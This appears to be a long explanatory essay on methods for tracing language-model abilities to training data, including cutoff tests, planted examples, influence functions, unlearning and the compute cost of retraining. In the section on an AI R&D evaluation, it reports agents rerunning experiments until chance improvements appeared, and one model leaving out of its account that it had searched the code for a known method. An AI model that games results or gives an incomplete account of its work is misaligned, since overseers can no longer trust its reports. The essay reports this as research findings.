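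We can't conclude much from either the good answer or the failures. Hla chose the observations knowing which ones would matter, and the prompts included the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. Luo and colleagues report that the tuned version of the model learned from answers written freely by a modern language model, so modern physics may have shaped its replies. The failures come from a model of 3.3 billion parameters that could say something correct about only 13.5% of the events before its cutoff, and a much more capable model might do better with the same text.

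Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that making language models larger won't be enough. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference, which planetary motion can illustrate:

| Inference | Starts from | Produces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A rule and a case | A result | Newton's law and a planet's position give its next position |
| Induction | Many cases and results | A rule | Records of many orbits give a formula that fits them |
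| Abduction | A rule and a surprising result | A new case or a new rule | Mercury's orbit shifts unexpectedly, so there is an unseen planet, or gravity works differently |

Before 1915, physicists had few observations that pointed to a new theory of gravity. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and the one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which some astronomers explained by a hidden planet they named Vulcan. Zahavy concludes that Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by induction, and that he couldn't have deduced its starting assumptions, because deduction itself needs assumptions. In Zahavy's view, Einstein must have used abduction, by imagining physical experiences. Zahavy believes that a language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of inventing them. As a remedy, Zahavy suggests models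 that can simulate the physical world.

The Decoder, a technology news site, explains that Zahavy denies only that language models can do the harder form of abduction, which is inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words. They can do the easier form, choosing the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease. By this standard, proposing Vulcan would be an example of the easier form, because astronomers already knew what a planet was.

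The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because there can be plenty of relevant text even when there are few observations. Zahavy notes that the work of the physicist Ernst Mach helped motivate Einstein's search, and that work could also be in the training text of a model with a 1911 cutoff. The Ruffian, a newsletter that extends Zahavy's argument, suggests that deep convictions, such as Einstein's belief that the universe is a unified whole, guide scientists to explanations that the data don't point to. But many such convictions are written down too. And even if Einstein needed to imagine physical sensations, another route to the theory might not require them.

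Experiments give mixed evidence. Zhang describes work by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different wrong law of gravity for each system instead of finding the one law behind them all. Because it had plenty of data and still missed the general principle, it failed at induction in Zahavy's terms. Language models are supposed to have mastered induction, so the result doesn't support the claim that abduction is the missing step.

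In May 2026, four months after Zahavy's paper, an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan calls this a conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions instead of just searching through possibilities. He adds that the system still combined ideas from the existing literature, and he doesn't consider the result a leap like Einstein's. The result counts against the broad claim that AI can't produce new concepts, but not against Zahavy's narrower claim about inventing the starting assumptions of a physical theory. A more direct test of that claim would use a vintage model that is strong enough to do physics and whose training text has been carefully checked to exclude relativity.

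### A cutoff that happened by accident

Every language model is trained only on text from before some date, so each later discovery creates a natural experiment. Owen and Bye (2026) used one in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had never seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time for experiments and no internet access.

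Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also slowed training. Adjusting for this, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and Sol seemed to have adapted older methods from its training data. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, so the researchers had to exclude those gains. An evaluation that relied on the models' own reports would have overstated their inventiveness.

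Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably trained on the SDPO paper and appeared to remember its details. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention the method in its account of the work, but it had searched the code it was given for "SDPO". Owen and Bye believe that memory explains most of Astra's score. They are likely right, but the newer models may also be better at planning and running experiments, so the difference in scores between generations doesn't isolate the effect of having seen the paper.

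Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. In another test, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper to read, without changing the model, and it still didn't match the original result. The models that lacked the paper may therefore have failed partly because they couldn't implement a good idea, not only because they couldn't think of one.

The 1911 test would have the same problem, since a model might have the right physical idea and then fail at the mathematics. Researchers could run it twice, once with only the evidence available at the time and once with Einstein's assumptions added to the prompt. If the model succeeded only the second time, the missing step would be the one Zahavy describes. If it failed both times, researchers would learn little about whether it could have had the idea.

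## Cheaper substitutes for retraining

All the comparisons so far required training at least one more model, or repeating part of a training run from a checkpoint. Few people can afford to do that with a large model even once, let alone for every capability they want to test. Researchers have four cheaper ways to connect a capability to training data:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it departs from a with-and-without comparison |
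|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | A corpus with new texts planted in it | The change that the planted texts cause | It measures what new examples add, not what the model needed from existing ones |
| Correlation | A finished model and phrase counts from its training data | How closely the model's outputs follow the counts | Researchers change nothing, so other causes remain possible |
| Influence functions | A finished model, a test item and training documents | An estimated effect for each document | The estimate describes a tiny change to the finished model, not a new training run |
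| Unlearning | A finished model and documents to forget | The ability lost after further training | The model has already learned from the documents |

Insertion still requires training a model, but one training run can serve many experiments.

### Planting examples

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained four pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. In each pair, the standard model trained on ordinary English web text, and the other trained on the same text with planted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions. The researchers randomly chose how many times each of these texts would appear, from 0 to 256. To keep the counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 web documents that matched a planted text. The planted copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, so they displaced very little ordinary text.

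With this design, researchers can compare texts with many copies to texts with none within a single model to see how repetition affects recall. They can also compare twins on the texts with no copies to see whether the model learned anything that extends beyond what it saw.

Planting a single copy of a test question in the training data was enough to raise accuracy on planted questions from three tests in the models trained on 100 billion tokens. On other questions from the same tests, models trained with planted questions did no better than the standard models, apart from small gains on one test and in some settings of another. They did worse on WinoGrande, in which a model fills a blank with one of two options. When the researchers planted WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions and tested them as fill-in-the-blank sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

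By contrast, fine-tuning on half of MuSR improved scores on the other half almost as much. Fine-tuning concentrates on the test questions, whereas here they were scattered through a long training run. Wei and colleagues suggest that a handful of test questions in pretraining is too few to teach the task. The tests also differ, so the amount of training on test questions may not fully explain the contrast.

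The researchers also trained models on reworded copies of the biographies, and these models could still supply people's personal details. With many repetitions in training, the 8-billion-parameter version did better than the model trained on exact copies when the prompt contained only a name. But training on reworded MMLU questions did not help a model answer the originals.

The timing of the planted texts also mattered. When the researchers planted them only in the first quarter of training, the final 1-billion-parameter model had not retained them. When they planted them only in the last quarter, the model recalled more than one trained on them throughout. The fading that Speck and Shepard measured for single passages can therefore also affect repeated texts.

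### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reduced the retraining needed by combining ten experiments in one training run. They retrained a small OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, of which the experiments changed 1.8%, and compared it with the existing model. They also trained versions with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

One experiment replaced 0.09% of the training data with synthetic school mathematics problems. The model became much better at such problems. It also improved slightly on problems that needed more steps than any it had trained on, so it had learned something more general than the examples. This ability appeared only in models with at least 546 million parameters. In another experiment, adding four copies of test questions to the training data raised accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and adding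 144 copies raised it by 19 points.

These results are valid only if the experiments don't affect one another. Write Yᵢ(S) for the outcome of experiment i in a run that includes the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if

Yᵢ({i}) and Yᵢ({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution

for every experiment i and every set T of the others. Checking every combination of ten experiments would take 1,024 training runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead took a checkpoint, trained it briefly with one experiment's data making up about 1% of the text, and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment.

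To see whether the method could detect interference, Wei and colleagues tried it on standard tests that they expected to be related. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised the score on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference among the ten experiments, although the method didn't suit one of them. A brief test could miss effects that build up over a full run, so they checked more directly by training three more models, each with only one broad kind of planted text. The results closely matched those of the model trained on every kind.

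Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that experiments that change much of the data are more likely to interfere with one another. Planting a few texts about invented people is unlikely to affect how a model learns mathematics, but removing all arithmetic might well affect how it learns to program. The broadest ablations therefore probably can't share a training run with other experiments.

### Why adding is not the reverse of removing

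For the planted texts themselves, the comparison between twins is a true with-and-without comparison. The difficulty comes when researchers use it to explain how an ordinary model learned a skill. Removal compares S(D), the score of a model trained on the full data, with S(D without R). Insertion compares it with the score after adding new examples A:

effect of adding A = S(D with A) − S(D)

Suppose a corpus already contains 10,000 worked multiplication problems and the model scores 90%. Adding another 1,000 raises the score to only 91%. Worked problems could still matter a lot, because removing the original 10,000 might lower the score to 40%.

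The opposite mistake is possible too. In a corpus with no worked problems, planting 1,000 might raise the score from 40% to 80%. This would show that worked problems can teach multiplication, but a model trained on an ordinary corpus may have learned it from textbook explanations. Insertion tests whether examples are enough to produce a change but, unlike removal, not whether the model can do without them. Wei and colleagues also made sure that the rest of the corpus contained no copies of their planted texts, while naturally occurring examples often have many substitutes.

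### Comparing outputs with phrase counts

Correlational studies require no new training. In *Generalization V.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2025) counted how often related phrases from a task's input and output occurred together in a model's training data. For a question about France, such a pair might be "capital of France" and "Paris". They then measured how closely the probabilities the model gives to its outputs follow these counts, a correlation they call distributional memorization.

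They applied the method to the Pythia models and four tasks: translation, factual questions, world knowledge and mathematical reasoning. The correlation was strongest for factual questions. Larger models did better on all four tasks, but the correlation grew with size only for factual questions. In translation and reasoning, larger models produced more output that departed from the training data.

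The translation result fits the removal experiment on PaLM's data, in which the larger model lost less performance. But a correlation can mislead. Facts that appear often tend to concern famous subjects, which the corpus also describes in many other ways, so the model may have learned the answer from text other than the counted phrases. Kandpal and colleagues found a similar correlation and retrained a model for this reason.

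A weak correlation doesn't prove that the model is reasoning either. If every type of problem in a test is already common in the corpus, another thousand examples of one type may not change the output. The correlation would then be close to zero even if the model depended entirely on the examples in the corpus. Phrase counts also miss solutions that are worded differently, which were common among the programming problems in Olmo 3's training data.

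### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how removing a training example would change a model's output, without removing it. The calculation starts from the finished model and has three parts:

change in loss on q when z is removed ≈ (1/N) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here q is the test item, z is the training example and N is the number of training examples. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and the parameters would shift in that direction if z were removed. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the training loss, which affects how far the parameters shift in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives the size and direction of the shift. Multiplying by ∇L(q)ᵀ then gives the change in the loss on q. A positive result means that removing z would raise the loss on q, so the example helped.

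A model with one parameter shows the calculation. Suppose the parameter is a guess at a number, the training examples are 2, 4 and 9, and the loss is half the squared error. Training settles on the mean, 5. The gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 will move the guess by −4/3, to 3.67. Retraining without the 9 would actually give 3, the mean of 2 and 4. The predicted change is in the right direction but too small, because the formula extrapolates from a tiny reduction in the example's weight. With a thousand training examples instead of three, this error would be negligible.

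In a language model, the Hessian has far too many entries to compute, so researchers approximate it. They also need a gradient for every training document they score.

### Procedures for reasoning, documents for facts

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Scoring the whole training corpus for a single question would have taken about as much computation as training the model, so they sampled 5 million documents, totaling about 2.5 billion tokens.

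For each model, they used 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points, and simple equations, and they chose types that the model could usually solve. They then ranked the documents by how much each one influenced the model's answer, including its written steps.

The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents for that question 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. The answer to a reasoning question almost never appeared there, even when the sample contained it. A document that influenced a model's answer to one reasoning question also tended to influence its answers to others of the same type with different numbers. For most of the slope questions, several of the 100 highest-ranked documents showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical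 notation. Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from many documents instead of retrieving answers. This finding is evidence against recall of the same item, but it doesn't place the skill much higher on the ladder of removals, because a document that applies the slope formula to other numbers is still an example of the same problem type. Answers to slope questions also share wording and layout, so some of the shared influence may come from the format.

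The researchers checked their method by retraining, but with fine-tuning data. Removing the most influential documents lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. They did not retrain either model without the influential pretraining documents, so their main result is still an estimate.

### Do the estimates match retraining?

The formula assumes that training has a single best solution and that the model has reached it. Neither is generally true of neural networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested the consequences on small networks. For each of 20 random training examples, they retrained the network without that example. The table shows how well influence estimates matched two measures of the change in test loss for networks that recognize handwritten digits.

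| Network | Correlation with retraining from scratch | Correlation with a constrained change to the finished network |
|---|---|---|
| Simple multilayer network | −0.55 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Each correlation comes from only 20 examples, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the difference between the columns is unmistakable.

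Bae and colleagues traced the mismatch to five causes, three of which explained most of it. First, a network retrained from scratch can settle on a different solution from one that continues from the finished parameters. Second, researchers add a damping term to make the Hessian invertible, which holds the estimate close to those parameters. Third, training usually stops early, so further training changes the network for reasons unrelated to the missing example. The other two causes, the straight-line extrapolation and the approximate mathematics, mattered less when the researchers removed one example. But the extrapolation error rose sharply when they removed more, which is a problem for adding up individual estimates to predict the effect of removing a whole class.

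The right-hand column measures what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, which is how the finished network would change if it had to do worse on one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters nearly the same. They argue that influence functions estimate this change accurately and remain useful for tasks such as finding mislabeled data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the same interpretation for language models. This is a reasonable defense of the method, but it concedes that influence functions measure a small adjustment to the finished model. Such an adjustment can't show what the model would have learned without the examples, which is what a data ablation tests.

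### Later replies to the objection

One reply is that retraining only once is a poor standard. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) defines influence as a change in the distribution of outcomes across training runs. In one small example, removing a data point barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, influence functions can approximate an example's effect through a long enough training run, even without a single best solution. This helps explain why influence functions can work for neural networks.

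Randomness also affects the estimates. *f-INE* (2025) reports that three common methods gave inconsistent scores when the order of the data changed. In one case, an example scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later.

Another reply is to calculate the effect more exactly. *MAGIC* (2025) treats each training example's weight as adjustable and calculates how a small change in that weight would alter the final output, following the effect through every training step. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such calculation is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data. These predictions were nearly exact in the original tests.

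In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found that this accuracy didn't extend to a full training run on arithmetic. They trained models on problems that multiply and then add, and tested them on 200 problems that add and then multiply. Across 30,518 training steps, the numbers in the calculation grew so large that 45% of the scores were unusable. When they limited this growth, the predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with the results of retraining. Over stretches of 100 steps in a model with 152 million parameters, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

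Even the accurate rankings of individual blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the rankings from runs where the researchers changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm. Which blocks mattered therefore depended mostly on the run, but the kinds of data that mattered were more consistent.

To test those kinds directly, Lee and colleagues returned to a checkpoint that solved 17 of the 200 problems and continued training it, leaving out one kind of arithmetic data at a time. They ran each condition three times, along with a control that removed data at random.

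| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Procedures in words | 144 |
| Procedures in code | 139 |
| Single-step facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The influence scores ranked the four kinds of arithmetic data in the same order as retraining did, but with only four items, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24. The collapse without worked examples may also have little to do with arithmetic. Only the worked examples had the same format as the test, so without them the model may not have learned that format.

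### Checking what the rankings find

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to check whether influence functions pick out direct evidence. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or state a particular fact. They kept the test items that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences were among those removed for the other model.

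For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten came from the removal set. The highest figure was 30% for words like "himself", where a simple keyword search scored 100%, and 35% for facts. The researchers used only one random seed, so some items may have entered the comparison by chance.

Ranking a sentence from outside the removal set as influential isn't necessarily a mistake. For "The boy hurt himself", an influential sentence might resemble "The boy hurt his knee", which is plausible indirect evidence. Dai and colleagues' retraining experiments support this reading, since their models depended on such sentences. For facts, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Sentences with only one name may matter too, since Nadkarni and colleagues stopped models from learning facts only when they replaced documents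 with either name. But an influential sentence might also just make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a city.

Computing the estimates for large models is becoming easier. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compressed the stored gradients enough to search 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters. Checking such estimates is harder, because it requires the retraining that the method was meant to avoid. Li and colleagues used GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, to compare predictions with retrained models.

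### Unlearning parts of the corpus

Unlearning can test influence estimates on a larger model. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 5.7 million documents from Olmo 3's training data into 576 groups by topic and format, then estimated each group's average influence on four tests. ARC-Challenge and the MMLU questions on science and social science drew on similar groups, especially technical documentation. SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, drew more on literature, social life and customer support.

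For each of 24 topics, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter base model to forget the documents with the most influence on a test. In separate runs, they made it forget random documents from the same topic. They measured the damage as the drop in accuracy after unlearning.

On SocialIQA, forgetting the influential documents clearly did more damage than forgetting random ones. The evidence was weak for MMLU's science questions, where one statistical test found a difference and another did not. There was no significant difference for MMLU's social science questions, and on ARC-Challenge forgetting the influential documents did slightly less damage. Ai2, which develops Olmo, mentions only the SocialIQA result in its article *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026).

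Both sets of documents came from the same topic, so this control tests whether influence picks out the right documents within a topic, not whether literature as a whole matters more to social reasoning than, say, software documentation does.

The test is also partly circular. The influence method selects documents whose gradients point in the same direction as those of the test questions, so unlearning those documents should also make the model do worse on the questions. This could happen even if the model had originally learned social reasoning from other text. The SocialIQA result is evidence that the documents and the test rely on overlapping parts of the finished model, which is weaker than evidence that the documents taught the skill.

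### An unlearned model is not a never-trained one

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term "unlearning" only for methods that aim to match retraining. If D is the training data and F is the set to forget, unlearning succeeds when

distance(unlearned models, models trained on D without F) ≤ τ

where τ is a small tolerance and the distance compares distributions over many runs. Most methods for language models have a different aim, such as making certain answers less likely or training the model to refuse. A low score on questions about the forgotten material can't distinguish these from real removal.

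An unlearned model can retain knowledge that a model never trained on the data would lack. Yoon and colleagues describe studies in which a little fine-tuning, or storing the parameters with less precision, restored supposedly unlearned material. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, unlearning had also mostly hidden the skill. Broader skills learned from the data may also survive. If a model learned to reason from a set of mathematics solutions, making it fail on those problems may not remove its ability to solve others.

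Unlearning can also leave a model less capable than one trained without the documents from the start. A model trained without worked multiplication problems might have learned to multiply from textbook explanations. A model trained with the problems may never have had to learn from the explanations, and unlearning the problems afterwards doesn't give it another chance to do so. Unlearning can damage abilities unrelated to the forgotten data, too. A large drop in accuracy may therefore exaggerate how much the model depended on the documents, and a small drop may mean that the method failed to remove what the model learned from them.

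The direct check is to train a small model without the documents and compare it with the unlearned version. TOFU, a test for unlearning methods, includes this comparison. It uses the probabilities that both models give to correct and incorrect answers, so a model doesn't automatically pass by refusing to answer. But Yoon and colleagues point out that several later studies used TOFU without the retrained model and counted any failure to reproduce an answer as forgetting.

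## What the comparison can show for very large models

Researchers can check the cheaper methods only against retrained models, and nearly all the retrained models so far had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest models, whose abilities people argue about most, are rarely retrained for comparison, mainly because of the cost.

### The cost of a clean comparison

The usual estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a model is:

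C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and C is the number of operations. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Computing the gradient takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those.

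A clean design has three conditions: the full data, the data without the removal set, and the random-removal control. With five seeds each, that makes 15 training runs. The table compares the cost for two models. The first comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), which studied the removal of certain biology texts, and the second is hypothetical.

| Model | Operations for one run | Operations for 15 runs |
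|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²² | 3.4 × 10²³ |
| 500 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 × 10²⁶ |

One run of the larger model takes about as much compute as 2,600 runs of the smaller one. A developer who has already trained the larger model could count it as one of the 15 runs, but would still need 14 more. The developer would also have to repeat any later training stages, such as fine-tuning, for each of those 14.

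Finding the removal set costs little by comparison. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the computation that training did.

Testing several capabilities together reduces the number of runs needed for each. If ten removal sets are about the same size, they can share the full-data runs and the random-removal control, so ten experiments need 60 runs instead of 150. A developer could also use a smaller model. The compute for one run of the hypothetical model would cover the whole 15-run design on a model with about 130 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens. That model would still be very large, but the developer would have to give up a full-size training run to do the experiment.

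### How many runs a small drop needs

Five seeds may be too few or more than enough, depending on how much the runs vary. To study this variation, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to the existing five for the smaller Pythia models, giving ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in their starting parameters and in the order and grouping of the training text.

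Accuracy was generally similar across seeds, with two exceptions among the 50 runs. Both were 410-million-parameter models whose loss had jumped during training. A researcher who picked two of the ten runs at that size at random, one for each twin, would have had a 38% chance of picking at least one of these outliers, and might then have blamed the removal set for a failure of the training run. Such a jump would be visible in the loss curve, so researchers can set a rule in advance for discarding runs and apply it to every condition.

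Models with similar scores still disagreed about individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test where both models spread their answers evenly, a kappa of 0.5 means they give different answers to 37.5% of the questions. A researcher who compares a single pair of twins question by question will therefore find many differences that the removed data did not cause.

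The number of runs needed also depends on the size of the drop. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score between seeds and δ the true drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs roughly this many runs:

n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

With few runs, researchers must also estimate σ from little data, so they need one or two more runs. The table gives the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point drop. Its σ values are assumed for illustration, because the real value differs by test and model.

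| Spread between seeds | Runs per condition | Runs for three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3 | 9 |
| 1 point | 6 | 18 |
| 2 points | 17 | 51 |
| 3 points | 37 | 111 |

With five seeds per condition, researchers would detect a 2-point drop 79% of the time if the standard deviation across seeds were 1 point, but only 29% of the time if it were 2 points. Adding test questions makes each model's score more precise, but it doesn't replace additional runs, because all of a model's answers reflect the same training run.

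Giving twins the same starting parameters and data order can reduce the number of runs needed, as long as their scores are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the design needs about half as many runs. Long training may weaken the correlation, since small changes to the data make models diverge.

Large effects need far fewer runs. If a removal lowers a score from 90% to chance, one pair of models trained with and without the data is fairly convincing, provided the training went smoothly and smaller models' scores vary by only a few points between runs. At the largest scale, ablations are therefore most useful for removals that researchers expect to have large effects. But little is known about how much large models' scores vary between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues' largest models had 410 million parameters. They also describe ten 7-billion-parameter runs by another team,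 but the saved models from those runs are not public.

### Do small ablations predict large ones?

The solution that would take the least compute is to run the experiment on small models and extend the result to large ones. Rathi and Radford tested how the effect of removing data changes with model size, using models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed medical text and tried to preserve neighboring subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models of this size are too weak to show meaningful differences in dangerous abilities.

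They estimated how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model. The compute slowdown is the filtered model's training computation divided by that estimate. For the largest models, replacing individual medical tokens with a placeholder gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning an unfiltered model could match the filtered one with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30. Both figures grew with model size.

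A short derivation shows how the slowdown can grow even while the filtered model improves. Suppose that loss on medical text falls as a power of the training compute C, but more slowly for the filtered model, so β is smaller than α:

unfiltered loss = a × C^(−α), filtered loss = b × C^(−β)

Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives:

slowdown = (b / a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

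If β is half of α, the slowdown grows with the square root of the compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute makes it ten times larger. A researcher who measured the slowdown only in small models would underestimate it in large ones.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the trend. Rathi and Radford describe their models as spanning two orders of magnitude in compute, so an unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any of them. The estimate therefore seems to extrapolate the unfiltered trend below the range they measured. They also acknowledge that using loss as the measure favors token filtering, because filtering directly stops a model from learning to predict medical tokens.

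Rathi and Radford's other tests avoid that problem. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions, the 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data scored about as badly as guessing on two medical exams but did not noticeably decline in other subjects. In written answers to health questions, the models trained with token filtering were correct a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Comparing two small models can't show what data contributes to a skill that neither has. Rathi and Radford could run these tests only at the largest size because their smaller unfiltered models did too poorly for a loss to show.

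The effect of removing training data doesn't always grow with model size. It shrank in Briakou and colleagues' translation experiment and hardly changed in Marosi and Antal's chess experiments. Only the larger models learned a more general skill from Bordt and Pawelczyk's synthetic mathematics problems. A result at one small size is therefore weak evidence about a large model. Results at several sizes can show a trend, but a skill may still appear suddenly in models larger than any tested.

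The two studies also measured the effect on different scales, so a growing compute slowdown and a shrinking loss of translation points aren't necessarily opposite trends. As both twins approach a perfect score, the difference in points must shrink, even if one twin needed a thousand times more computation to get there.

Sometimes researchers only need to know which kind of data matters most. A small run could give the correct ranking of the removal sets even if its estimates of the effect sizes were all wrong. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the kinds of data that mattered varied less between runs than the individual blocks of text did, so small runs are probably a better guide to broad categories than to particular documents.

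### A larger removal with matched training

O'Brien and colleagues worked at a larger scale than Rathi and Radford and matched the amount of training more carefully. They compared an unfiltered model with two filtered ones. All three had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion tokens with a higher share of specialized and high-quality documents. The researchers repeated a little of the text left after filtering so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

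The strong filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first stage. In the second, it used a trained classifier to check the flagged documents, removed only 4.96%, and replaced them with flagged documents that the classifier had judged acceptable. The replacement kept the amount of scientific text about the same, which partly addresses the loss of useful text on neighboring subjects, a problem that a random-removal control does not address.

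The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on the target knowledge, where guessing yields 25%. They had trained the unfiltered model only until it reached about 50%, and spent the rest of their computing budget on the filtering experiments. The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one. When they had to rate the answers without seeing them listed as options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general tests showed no clear decline.

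This is strong evidence that the models had learned the target facts from the removed documents, and that the remaining text did not supply them. But the unfiltered score was only 25 points above chance, so the test could not easily distinguish a partial loss from a total one. Like the medical exams, it also mostly measures knowledge. Facts are what a model is least able to infer from other text, so these collapses in score don't predict how removing documents would affect a reasoning skill.

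### What blurs the removal at scale

The difference between slowdowns of 7,000 and 30 also shows how much a conclusion can depend on the method of removal. Filtering whole documents left the model with a good deal of medical ability. Filtering out individual tokens removed far more of it, so the model probably learned much of that ability from medical passages in documents about other subjects. A researcher who had filtered only whole documents might have credited it to general knowledge of biology and language.

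Reworded copies cause the same problem, as the duplicates in Olmo 3's training data showed. The training data for the largest commercial models is unpublished, so outsiders can't build the removal set or check what a developer's filter missed. They also can't tell whether the relevant data differs between two models with different names and release dates.

Deleted examples can also influence a model through text written by other models. Suppose a developer deletes every worked multiplication problem written by people but keeps a million textbook pages from an earlier model. If the earlier model learned from the deleted problems, its pages may contain new worked problems with different numbers, which a search for copies wouldn't find. Even if the developer removed those too, the earlier model's explanations of addition might be organized in a way that makes multiplication easier to learn.

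The earlier model can also pass on information without writing any of the training text. If it chose which documents to keep or graded the new model's answers, its judgments depended partly on the deleted problems. To remove this influence completely, the developer would have to retrain the earlier model without the problems, have it repeat its writing and grading, and then train the twin.

Retraining earlier generations of models might take relatively little extra compute. If each generation took a quarter of the compute of the next, retraining the previous two would add about 31% to the compute of the final run. Record-keeping is more likely to be the obstacle, because the developer would need the old data, code and prompts, and would have to know which model produced each document.

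When a model is trained in several stages, a developer has more places to miss relevant examples. O'Brien and colleagues filtered both of their stages. The second contained only 9% of the tokens, but it included extra specialized text, and their term list flagged a slightly higher share of its documents. If they had filtered only the first stage, they would have reintroduced the withheld examples near the end of training, when models can learn a missing skill quickly and have little time to forget it. Commercial models are often trained further on graded problems, so a developer would have to remove the relevant problems from those stages too.

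### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A proof found with one of the largest models shows how hard the question becomes in practice. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function (the inputs where it equals zero) have real part ½, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. These zeros govern how prime numbers are distributed.

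The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. A day later, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof are correct.

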